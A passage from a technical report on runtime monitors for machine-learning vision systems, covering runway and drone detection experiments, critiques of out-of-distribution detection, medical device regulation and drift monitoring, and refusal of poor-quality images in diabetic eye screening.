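| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 19.8% | 10.6% |
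| Cone and statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 36.6% | 34.9% |
| Cone and features | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 36.6% | 27.7% |
| Statistics and features | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35.1% | 27.3% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48.0% | 40.8% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 31% of all images even though the model's output was correct. In total, they rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would catch about 40.8% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance.

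Most of that small advantage comes from the internal-features monitor. It rejected about 234 images, of which 88 were errors, while random rejection would have caught about 47 errors. The landing-cone monitor caught 102 errors, compared with 92 for random rejection, and the image-statistics monitor caught 91, compared with 85. These last two differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

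The share of errors among accepted images follows the same pattern. It is 20.2% without a monitor. Monitoring the internal features alone reduces it to 18.1%, with 89% of the images accepted. Adding the other two monitors reduces it only to 17.7%, with 59% of the images accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is too low for a safety-critical system.

The cone's high rejection rate is partly an effect of the test set, since about a fifth of the images were taken from outside the cone, where an aircraft on a normal approach should rarely be. The check on image statistics should reject at most 8% of images like those in training at the team's example setting, but it rejected 19% of the test images. This suggests that the new runways differed from the training runways in brightness or texture, although the model did almost as well on the rejected images as on the rest.

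A much simpler check, raising an alarm whenever the detector returns no box, might have worked better. The detector's precision of 0.869 and recall of 0.781 imply about 1,990 boxes in 2,212 images, so at least 220 images had no box. Every test image contains a runway, so this check would have caught about half of the errors without rejecting any correct outputs. The estimate is rough because the published recall implies slightly more missed runways than the published error rate allows. It still shows that the result depends heavily on whether missed runways count as errors. A landing system that finds no runway at least has a sign that something is wrong, whereas a box in the wrong place gives it a false position.

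### Noise, fog and frosted glass

The team then damaged the test images in five ways, at three strengths each, and left the position data unchanged. This made the landing cone useless, so they tested only the other two monitors. Each figure in the table is a share of the images in its row.

| Damage | Model wrong | Rejected by image statistics | Errors accepted by image statistics | Errors accepted by both monitors |
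|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, small | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise, large | 81.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Defocus blur, small | 24.6% | 34.0% | 17.3% | 14.1% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fog, small | 24.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% | 12.6% |
| Fog, large | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Frosted blur, small | 27.2% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 18.4% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 27.5% |
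| Frosted blur, large | 40.7% | 71.7% | 12.4% | 10.1% |

In six of the 15 settings, the monitor based on image statistics missed no errors, but only because it rejected every image or nearly every image. This is sensible with large noise, when the model is wrong on four out of five images. With small noise, the model was still right on 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected almost all of those, so it scored the same as a switch that turned the system off at the first sign of noise would have.

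Dario and colleagues accept this drawback because such damage is rare in practice. In fog, the drawback is also acceptable because the ODD excludes fog. An aircraft in fog should not be using the detector, even though the model read 71% of the foggiest images correctly.

Frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, is the dangerous case. At medium strength it nearly doubled the model's error rate, yet the monitor based on image statistics rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as for undamaged images. Frosting probably moves pixels around locally without averaging them, so the picture keeps its brightness, its colours and many of its sharp edges, which are all the monitor measures.

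Monitoring the detector's internal features helped little. With large noise, it caught only 6% of the errors, fewer than random rejection would have. A likely reason is that this monitor checks the features of boxes the detector has drawn. When noise hides the runway completely, the detector draws no box, so the monitor raises no alarm.

### Going around

An alarm on one frame does not have to end a landing, because inertial and satellite navigation can guide the aircraft through a short gap. But the conditions that trigger alarms, such as low sun or a dirty lens, tend to last for the whole approach. If the system stays unavailable and the pilots cannot see the runway well enough to land by eye, they abandon the landing, climb away and either try again or fly to another airport (a go-around).

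Going around is often the safest choice. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, cites an analysis of 16 years of runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway), which found that going around could have prevented 83% of them. Just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach and went wrong only during the landing, so a monitor has to keep working until touchdown.

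A go-around carries a higher risk of losing control than other phases of flight, and flight crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding a performance limit of the aircraft. Blajev and Curtis also reviewed 64 accidents and serious incidents that involved a go-around, and judged that it created a high risk in 18 of them and a moderate risk in 25. These events were not a random sample, so they show how go-arounds fail but not how often. Crews seldom fly the manoeuvre, and its difficulty depends on where in the approach it begins.

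Pilots also tend not to go around when the rules require it. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, for instance too fast or badly lined up, and crews go around in only about 3% of those. That is about 12 go-arounds for unstable approaches in every 10,000 approaches. A monitor that wrongly ended one approach in 100 would add 100 more, and judging by the crews' own figures, about ten of those would have a potentially hazardous outcome.

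Blajev and Curtis nevertheless recommend automatic alerts for unstable approaches, and think they could be the single most effective way to improve pilots' decisions. Many pilots ignore the present rules because they find the criteria unrealistic. An alert that is usually right could change that. But three out of four alarms from the three runway monitors combined were wrong, and crews would probably learn to ignore alerts that unreliable too.

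### People on a landing pad

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the second experiment, in which the German Aerospace Center flew a six-rotor drone over an airfield at Cochstedt in October 2022. The drone stood in for an air taxi approaching its landing pad. A small neural network searched images from a downward-facing camera for people, at up to 15 frames a second, because an air taxi must not land if anyone is on the pad.

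The team had trained the network on a public collection of aerial photographs and on pictures from earlier flights. They used the training data and their own judgment to set the limits of the ODD, then deliberately went outside those limits.

| Condition | Limit for the network | Flights outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 20 to 50 m | 10 m, 15 m and 80 m |
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s | 15 m/s, twice |
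| Camera tilt | Up to 10° either way | 45° forward and 45° backward |

Six of the 12 flights broke at least one limit. The other six included one with no figures on the ground, one that ended after two minutes because of a power problem, and one with tape over the lens. The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and labelled the 684 figures in them by hand.

| | All labelled images | Inside the ODD |
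|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were real people) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of people detected) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The improvement is large, and the results support a stronger claim than the team makes. The network missed about 335 people in total. Its recall was 0.87 within the limits on height, speed and tilt, so at most about 55 of those misses can have happened there. Simple rules enforcing these limits would therefore have rejected the images containing more than four out of five of the missed people. By comparison, the landing cone caught less than a quarter of the runway detector's errors.

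The difference arises because moving the camera farther away or tilting it removes information that the network needs, while a runway seen from slightly outside the landing cone still looks much like a runway. A person photographed from 80 metres covers only a quarter as many pixels as from 40 metres, and tilting the camera by 45° shows people from an angle that the training pictures may lack.

The test of the drone's limits was also easier, because most of the flights outside them were far outside. The results therefore don't show whether 50 metres is a better limit than 60. The team does not report how many labelled images lay inside the ODD, so it is unknown how much the limits reduce availability.

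Even within the limits, the network missed about one person in eight in a single image. Torens and colleagues suggest hovering over the pad for a few seconds so that the network can process many images of it. That helps with misses that vary from frame to frame, but a person whose clothes match the concrete may go undetected in every frame. Such a miss is also harder to notice than a missed runway. There should be a runway in view during a landing, so failing to detect one is suspicious, but detecting nobody on a landing pad is normal and allows the landing to proceed.

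### Tape on the lens

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. They compared the four image statistics that Dario and colleagues later adopted. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same with and without the tape. The edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values separates the two groups.

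Blur averages neighbouring pixels, which leaves the mean brightness of the picture almost unchanged and has little effect on its mean saturation. Entropy is less obvious. The team calculates it as

H = −Σᵢ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. The formula counts how many pixels have each value and ignores where they are, so shuffling all the pixels of a photograph at random would leave its entropy exactly the same.

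The edge measure depends on where pixels are in the image, because it uses a filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours. The measure is the share of pixels where the filter's result is at least 25 on a scale up to 255. Suppose a painted line makes the grey value jump from 100 to 200 between two pixels. Along that row the filter gives 100, which counts as an edge. If blur spreads the jump over five equal steps of 20, the filter gives at most 20, which no longer counts as an edge.

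This explains why the measure worked well on tape but poorly on light frosting, which probably leaves many sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The tape test covered only one fault at one strength. The team also did not report how the tape affected the detection of people, so the test shows that a monitor can recognise this blur, but not how many errors it would prevent.

The flights had other limits. Mannequins on grey base plates stood in for people, which avoided flying over anyone, but none of them walked, crouched or lay down. All flights took place at one airfield within a week, in good daylight and over a fairly uniform background. Grass, parked cars or snow could change the results.

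The monitors marked the video with warnings for an operator on the ground and had no connection to the autopilot. In a real air taxi, Torens and colleagues would let the aircraft hover and check again, fly to another pad or hand over to a pilot. A false alarm is harmless as long as one of these options remains, but each uses battery, and someone could deliberately keep several pads blocked at once.

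### Is unfamiliar input the wrong target?

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector and found that it still missed some of the model's errors, so they argue that monitors should target those errors instead of OOD inputs. They also compared six real monitors on the same 54 combinations of data and network, and found that the ranking depends on whether the monitors are meant to catch errors or OOD images. One monitor that draws boxes in feature space, like the one in the runway experiment, was clearly the most cautious of the six at catching errors but not at catching OOD images. An engineer who chose a monitor from an OOD benchmark could therefore easily pick the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues suggest that researchers can keep the same methods but should score them on errors.

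In the runway test, the model got 19.5% of the images wrong among those that passed both monitors, the cone and the image statistics, and 21.2% wrong among those that either monitor rejected. Knowing whether an image was ordinary by these measures was therefore almost no help in deciding whether to trust the model's answer. However, four image statistics are a crude measure of familiarity, and a better detector might have separated the two groups more clearly.

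Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that most methods do not even detect unfamiliar inputs, because they rely on a network trained only to tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in the network's feature space, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Scores based on the network's output instead measure uncertainty about which label is right, which can be higher for an ordinary photograph of several objects than for a picture of something entirely new.

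This objection applies to the monitor of internal features, and its failure on noisy images fits the argument well. It does not apply directly to the landing cone or the image statistics, which never use the network. But Li and colleagues have a second argument that does reach the image statistics. A low probability p(x) under the training data is not the same as a high probability that x came from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule,

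p(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x)

so the answer also depends on how likely x is under the unknown source. Frosted blur is an example. Its brightness and colours are perfectly likely under the training data, but they are equally likely under a frosted lens, so measuring them cannot reveal the frost.

Dario and colleagues reply that no single monitor has to do everything, because the ODD monitor, the OOD monitor and the monitor of the model's behaviour address different threats and complement each other. As evidence, they note that the safety gain of the combined monitors nearly equals the sum of their separate gains. Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet worked on both papers, so some of the critics also wrote the reply.

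That evidence is weaker than it seems. The combined gain is 0.097, about three quarters of the sum of the separate gains, 0.127. Monitors that rejected images at random would also have gains that add up in this way, because they would rarely reject the same images. Three random monitors with the same rejection rates would together have caught about 42% of the errors, compared with 48% for the real ones. A better test is whether errors are more common among the images a monitor rejects than among those it accepts. On undamaged images, only the internal-features monitor clearly passes this test.

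Li and colleagues tested the idea of complementary monitors on ordinary photographs by adding a feature-based score to an output-based one. For some networks, the sum did better than either score alone on pictures of textures, but it had no clear advantage on two other collections. Both scores failed when the network's features did not distinguish two things, because both came from the same network.

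The results on damaged images are the best support for the reply. Image statistics detect heavy noise and defocus, for which the internal features are nearly useless. In clean images, the internal features detect errors, while the statistics are no better than chance. The two would probably work better together if the statistics had wider limits and rejected only severely damaged images, but Dario and colleagues did not test this.

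### Checking the answer against the runway

A monitor can avoid the question of familiarity altogether by checking the answer against known facts. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that receivers use to find faulty satellite signals. Their network marks the four corners of the runway and estimates an uncertainty σ for each coordinate. The system knows the real runway's dimensions, so it finds the aircraft position and attitude that fit the four marks best, calculates where the corners should then appear, and measures the differences r:

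T = Σᵢ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

Four corners supply eight coordinates, and estimating position and attitude uses six, which leaves two for checking. If the uncertainties are accurate, T exceeds 13.8 in about one ordinary image in 1,000, so engineers can use 13.8 as a threshold with a known false-alarm rate.

The team had noticed that the network sometimes placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position makes a real runway look like that. When they introduced the same mistake into the results for their 1,261 validation images, the values of T were clearly separated from the normal ones. This is much better than any of the three runway monitors did, but the test covered only one kind of mistake, introduced artificially. The uncertainties may also be wrong on unfamiliar images. If they are too large, the check misses faults, and if they are too small, it raises too many alarms.

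In a later paper, Valentin and colleagues again used the network's internal features, this time breaking them down into 512 recurring patterns. They trained a simple classifier on 34 of these to predict whether the network had found enough of a runway to be trusted. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, but the test only compared pictures that showed a runway with pictures cropped so that all four corners of the runway lay outside the frame. Detecting a missing runway is much easier than detecting that the network has misplaced one.

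The geometric check cannot detect errors that agree with one another. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same dimensions, all four marks fit perfectly, and the system calculates a precise position relative to the wrong runway. Comparing that position with satellite navigation would reveal the mistake if the runways are far enough apart. But if the camera is there to guide the aircraft when satellite navigation fails, this comparison will be unavailable when the crew needs it.

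## What medical device regulators require before and after approval

The runway and drone experiments scored monitors on single images. Medical device regulators mostly ask makers to look for changes across many patients, and focus much less on whether a device should reject one patient's image.

### Intended use and risk class

A regulator clears or approves a medical device for an intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the device does, for which patients, and who uses it. Suppose a classifier looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's list. A child's X-ray is outside its intended use, which serves part of the purpose of a car's operational design domain (ODD). But this limit is mainly an instruction to the hospital, and the software may have no way to enforce it.

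The intended use also determines the device's risk class, which sets the evidence the maker needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses three classes.

| Class | Example | Usual route to market | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Tongue depressor | No review before sale | That it follows general rules on manufacturing, labelling and reporting |
| II | Most image-analysis software | 510(k) notification | That the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market |
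| Usually II | First device of a new type | De Novo request | That it is safe and effective under controls the FDA then sets for the type |
| III | Implanted pacemaker | Premarket approval (PMA) | That it is safe and effective, usually with its own clinical trials |

An AI device can use the 510(k) route even if the older device it is compared with contains no AI, as long as both have the same intended use and the new one raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. This gives manufacturers little reason to add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector when the older device accepts every image.

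The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, sorts devices into four classes. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the maker's evidence. A missed collapsed lung can kill, so a strict reading would put the classifier in class III. Its maker could argue for a lower class because a radiologist still reads every image.

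### An unsuitable scan under ISO 14971

Medical devices sometimes receive images they were never meant to read. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) mentions chest X-rays turning up among photographs of the retina. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines terms that makers can use to work out what could follow. Suppose a hospital's software automatically sends every chest X-ray, including those of children, to the collapsed-lung classifier.

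| Term | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A wrong "nothing suspicious" result |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose someone to the hazard | A child with a collapsed lung waits at the bottom of the list |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health, property or the environment | Injury or death because treatment came late |
| Risk control | A measure that reduces the risk or keeps it within limits | A check that stops children's X-rays from getting a priority score |

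Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which engineers often split in two:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose the hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, 100 of them of children. Two of the children have a collapsed lung and the classifier misses one, so P₁ is one in 10,000 per image. If the delay injures one in ten such children, P₂ is one in ten, and the hospital can expect one injury every ten years. Staff there would probably not notice a pattern, but 1,000 similar hospitals would injure 100 children a year between them.

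The maker can't dismiss this risk by pointing to the words "adults only" on the label, because the standard also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. It ranks the possible controls in order of preference:

1. Make the design itself safer, for instance by training the classifier on children's X-rays too.
2. Add a protective measure, such as an OOD detector that passes unfamiliar images to the radiologist without a score.
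3. Give users information or training, such as a warning on the label.

A monitor is therefore better than a warning but worse than a model that can handle the image. The maker has to verify that the monitor works and check whether it creates new risks. One such risk here is that a false alarm on an adult's X-ray removes the priority that might have got the patient treated sooner. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so the maker has to define and justify one.

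### Software safety classes under IEC 62304

IEC 62304 covers how makers develop and maintain medical software. Under the version amended in 2015, the maker classifies each software system by the worst harm it could contribute to, after allowing for protections outside that system.

| Class | Possible harm | Main development work |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or no unacceptable risk | Requirements and tests of the whole system |
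| B | Injury that is not serious | The same, plus an architecture and tests of the parts and how they fit together |
| C | Death or serious injury | The same, plus a detailed design for each unit of code |

Without outside protections, the collapsed-lung classifier would be class C. If hospital procedure guaranteed that a radiologist read every X-ray within minutes, the remaining risk might be acceptable and the class could fall to A. An OOD detector in a separate, independent system could also lower the class, but one built into the classifier's own software couldn't, because only outside protections count. EASA doesn't allow this kind of reduction for items inside a machine-learning component.

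When choosing a class, the maker assumes that the software will fail, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an undiscovered programming error. This rule is cautious for ordinary code, but a maker could complete all the class C work without finding out how the classifier handles unfamiliar images. ISO 26262 leaves much the same gap for cars.

### What the FDA asks about inputs

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (7 January 2025) covers this gap in more detail. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA had put it on a lower-priority list the year before. Even the final version will contain recommendations, and a maker can instead use another approach that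 satisfies the law.

| Topic | What the FDA recommends | What it leaves to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible inputs | List the compatible machines and imaging protocols | Whether the software checks each image against the list |
| Input quality | Describe any quality checks and how they fit the intended use | Whether to have any, and how strict to make them |
| Test data | Use sites that did not supply training data, perhaps at least three in the US | Which sites and patients to include |
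| Robustness | Test reasonably foreseeable changes in the inputs, in proportion to the risk | Which changes to test |
| Known limits | State them on the label, such as few training cases of a rare form of a disease | Whether the device itself warns of such a case |

The strongest support for building devices that refuse some images comes from the FDA's advice on cleaning data. The FDA wants makers to justify any exclusions from the test set by showing that they match the processing in the finished device. Suppose a maker drops 5% of its test images as too blurred and reports 95% accuracy on the rest. Unless the device also refuses blurred images, the reported figure doesn't describe its performance in a hospital. However, a maker could instead keep the blurred images in the test set, accept a slightly lower figure and build no check for blur.

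For risk management, the FDA recommends ISO 14971 and a companion document on machine learning, AAMI CR34971. It also asks for results by subgroup, such as sex, age, ethnicity, site and equipment. A maker with an OOD detector should arguably report refusals for the same subgroups. Like SMIRK's autoencoder with the road worker, a medical detector could mostly refuse patients with unusual anatomy while accuracy on everyone else looks excellent.

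### Data drift and monitoring plans

The FDA is more explicit about drift, which might begin when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to serve an older population. Users are least likely to notice its effects when the process is highly automated, or when the device predicts an outcome that a different doctor will discover months later.

A monitoring plan would describe how the maker collects and analyses data to detect changes in performance and their likely causes. Likely causes include shifts in the inputs, patients or disease prevalence, and data faults such as missing values and duplicate records. The plan would also cover how the maker deploys corrections. The FDA doesn't specify which statistical test to use, where to set an alarm limit or how often to check.

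Whether a maker has to submit a monitoring plan depends on its route to market. The FDA generally doesn't require one for a 510(k) unless it has already made monitoring a condition for that type of device. It can set such a condition for a new device type through a De Novo request, and it can require a plan as a condition of a PMA. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, so for most of them the plan is optional in the application. Makers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* traces this surveillance system back to hardware such as stents and hip implants. It is harder to tell whether a classifier's wrong answer is a malfunction than whether a broken implant is, because a device with a stated sensitivity of 90% is expected to miss one in ten positive cases.

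### The FDA's own experiments

The FDA also runs a research programme on monitoring, and its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists separate projects on OOD inputs and data drift. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, most of them FDA researchers, tried to detect both with the same score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024).

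They trained a network on the ordinary images and used it to turn each image into a list of features. The score is the cosine similarity between the new image's features z and the average μ of the ordinary ones:

c(x) = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The monitor flags a single image if its score is more than three standard deviations from the ordinary mean. The table shows results for the best network in each test.

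| Ordinary images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images flagged | Ordinary images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal CT slices | CT slices in other directions | 98.5% | 11.6% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Other scans, such as MRI and bone X-rays | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% |
| Chest X-rays from a US collection | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 85.2% | 17.4% |

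The CT result is the least impressive because the network had trained on labelled examples of both kinds of slice, and each image was only 28 pixels across. In the X-ray tests, the network had learned only to tell healthy chests from abnormal ones. An autoencoder flagged 91% of the scans that were not chest X-rays, but only 1.4% of the unfamiliar CT slices.

If the scores followed a bell curve, a limit of three standard deviations would wrongly flag about three ordinary images in 1,000. The actual number ranged from nine to 174 per 1,000, so a maker would have to measure the false-alarm rate instead of calculating it from a bell curve.

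At the hospital with the collapsed-lung classifier, a detector that matched the results reported for children's X-rays would stop about 85 of the 100 children's X-rays each year. It would also flag about 1,475 of the 9,900 adult X-rays, or about 17 for every child's X-ray it stopped. Checking the patient's age in the image file would work better, as long as the recorded age is correct, much as simple limits worked well in the drone test.

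The Spanish result shows the danger of rejecting images too readily. Those images are the same broad type as the training images, and a classifier might read many of them correctly. A device that rejected 85% of a new hospital's images would be of little use there. A drift alarm would instead prompt the maker to test the classifier on that hospital's patients.

To detect drift, Zamzmi and colleagues average each day's scores and apply a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they become conspicuous. With xᵢ as the average on day i, μ₀ as its normal value and k as an allowance for ordinary variation, the sum for downward shifts is:

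Sᵢ = min(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ + k)

A matching sum tracks upward shifts, and the alarm sounds when either sum is further than h from zero. Common settings are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h. If the daily average drops by one standard deviation and stays there, the sum that tracks downward shifts falls by half a standard deviation a day and passes the limit on the ninth day. A rule that flags only days more than three standard deviations from normal would take about 44 days on average to catch the same shift.

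Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In the chest X-ray simulation, between 0% and 1% of each day's images were other kinds of scan during the first month, and between 2% and 4% in the second. CUSUM detected the change on its first day, and took two days to detect a similar change in the CT slices. It also quickly detected the arrival of children's X-rays, but in that simulation it had raised false alarms before the change. An alarm doesn't show what caused it, and Zamzmi and colleagues warn that an apparent change in patients' ages could come from a different site or imaging technique.

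### From a drift alarm to a model update

After an alarm, the hospital should look for the cause and decide with the developer whether anything needs correcting, according to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*. If the model needs retraining, the maker may have to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids this for changes the FDA has authorized in advance. The agency issued a draft policy on these plans in 2023 and guidance in December 2024. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the final version to 18 August 2025.

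The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data, retraining, evaluation and updates, so a maker can use it to connect a drift alarm to a new version of the model. Suppose the authorized plan allows retraining for new X-ray detectors, and one hospital replaces its equipment:

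1. The CUSUM passes its limit a few days later.
2. The maker and the hospital trace the shift to the new detector and rule out other causes.
3. The maker checks the classifier against radiologists' readings of the new images and finds that it misses more collapsed lungs than before.
4. The maker collects labelled images as the protocol specifies and retrains the model.
5. The new version has to meet the plan's accuracy limits on test images that the developers have not used, from both old and new detectors.
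6. If it passes, the maker releases it and updates the label. If it fails, the old model stays in place, and the hospital may have to stop using it with the new detector.

The third step matters because a shift in the inputs doesn't always harm performance, and retraining a model that still works could make it worse. The plan also limits what the maker can do. If the alarm came from children's X-rays, extending the classifier to children would change its intended patients and probably need a new application.

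If a maker tests successive updates of a model on the same images and releases the version that scores best, that version's score may be partly due to luck with those images. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* lists safe reuse of test data and how much change is acceptable among its open research problems. Collecting new labelled images for every update would avoid the reuse problem, but it takes time, and patients depend on the old model until the update is released.

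### Monitoring devices in use

The FDA is still gathering evidence on how well monitoring works outside simulations. On 30 September 2025, it asked for public comments (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that makers mostly evaluate AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The agency asked which measures, data sources and tools makers and hospitals use, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they respond when performance declines. It did not ask when a device should refuse a single input. In August, the FDA (2026) sought comments on generative AI devices, including on monitoring after sale, so further rules may follow.

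In the EU, Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to run a post-market surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk. The manufacturer must collect and analyse data on the device throughout its life and use them to update its risk management and correct problems. Manufacturers of class IIb and III devices must write a safety report at least once a year, and manufacturers of class IIa devices at least every two years. All manufacturers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if it involves a death.

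The regulation doesn't mention distribution shift, but *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* shows how a maker could monitor for it. The maker of an eye-screening tool would periodically compare images from clinics with those from its clinical validation, without needing an outside auditor. Article 88 also requires makers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that aren't individually serious. Like a CUSUM, this can reveal a problem only after the device has been used on many patients.

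The regulation's general safety requirements allow for a check on each image. They rank risk controls in much the same order as ISO 14971 and count alarms as protective measures. But whether a device needs an alarm for unfamiliar images depends on the maker's risk analysis and the notified body's view of it.

### The patient in front of the device

In the first month of the chest X-ray simulation, about 15 of the 3,000 images weren't chest X-rays. A drift monitor should not raise an alarm about them, because they are part of the normal background. If the images had come from real patients, each patient could have received a meaningless result. Averaging hides such images, since one that is ten standard deviations from normal moves the average of 100 images by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Even if the monitor raises an alarm on the first day of a change, the device has already processed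 that day's images.

Regulators have some good reasons to concentrate on drift. Hospitals take most scans under controlled conditions, and a radiologist who opens an image will immediately notice if it shows the wrong body part, such as a knee. Drift is harder for a person to see and can affect thousands of patients. False refusals also cause problems, as the results from the Spanish hospital show.

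These reasons are much weaker when nobody looks at the image. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers devices that would clear X-rays without a radiologist. It warns that incident reports would probably be inadequate because people report so few problems with medical devices, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample. Such a sample is a sensible way to estimate the error rate, but it would miss most individual errors. If ten of 10,000 "normal" results are wrong and radiologists re-read 200 of the 10,000, there is an 82% chance that the sample contains none of the errors. On average, nearly all of the ten affected patients would go home with the wrong result.

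Technology is not the main obstacle to checking each image. Zamzmi and colleagues compute a score for every image before they average the scores, so a maker that monitors drift this way could also reject the most extreme images with almost no extra work. A limit much looser than three standard deviations would reject MRI scans and images of knees but accept most children's X-rays. The rejections would also help to detect drift. If a device normally rejects two images a day, eight or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in 900 days, so the maker would have good reason to call the hospital.

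## Eye screening and medical imaging: when a device refuses an input

Some medical devices refuse individual images, and the best-studied ones screen people with diabetes for eye disease. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors treat this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, most successfully when they find it early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. With screening software, a family doctor's practice can photograph the retina and get a result within minutes, without an eye specialist.

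### How IDx-DR checks a photograph

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI device in medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (2023). The device looks for swelling of the central retina or retinopathy that is more than mild, and patients with either should see a specialist.

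One algorithm judges the quality of the photographs, and a second makes the diagnosis from photographs that pass. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the procedure:

1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the point of sharpest vision and one on the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.
2. Separate detectors check whether the photographs show the right area of the retina and whether focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough.
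3. If the set fails, the device reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again, up to three attempts in all.
4. If the third attempt fails, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and makes up to three more attempts.
5. If these fail too, the device returns "insufficient quality" and no diagnosis.

When an eye-screening device refuses an image, the patient is still in the chair and the operator has time to fix the problem, unlike when an alarm sounds during a landing.

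### The pivotal trial

IDx, the device's maker, funded the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States from January to July 2017. None had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the device after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and expert readers graded these without seeing the device's results. The table covers the 852 participants with a complete expert grading.

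| Device's result | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient quality | 10 | 23 |

After statistical adjustment, the device's sensitivity in the trial was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Both figures leave out the 33 people (3.9%) whom the device refused. Ten of the 33 had the disease, so it was at least as common in the refused group as in the rest. If a practice refers everyone the device refuses, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) reach a specialist, compared with 173 (83%) if it sends them home.

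The low refusal rate depended on the eye drops. Of the participants with a result, about 65% passed on the first attempt and 76% passed without drops. The other 24% needed drops, and five out of six of them passed on the first attempt after receiving them. Without drops, the device would have refused about 27% of the 852 participants.

### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

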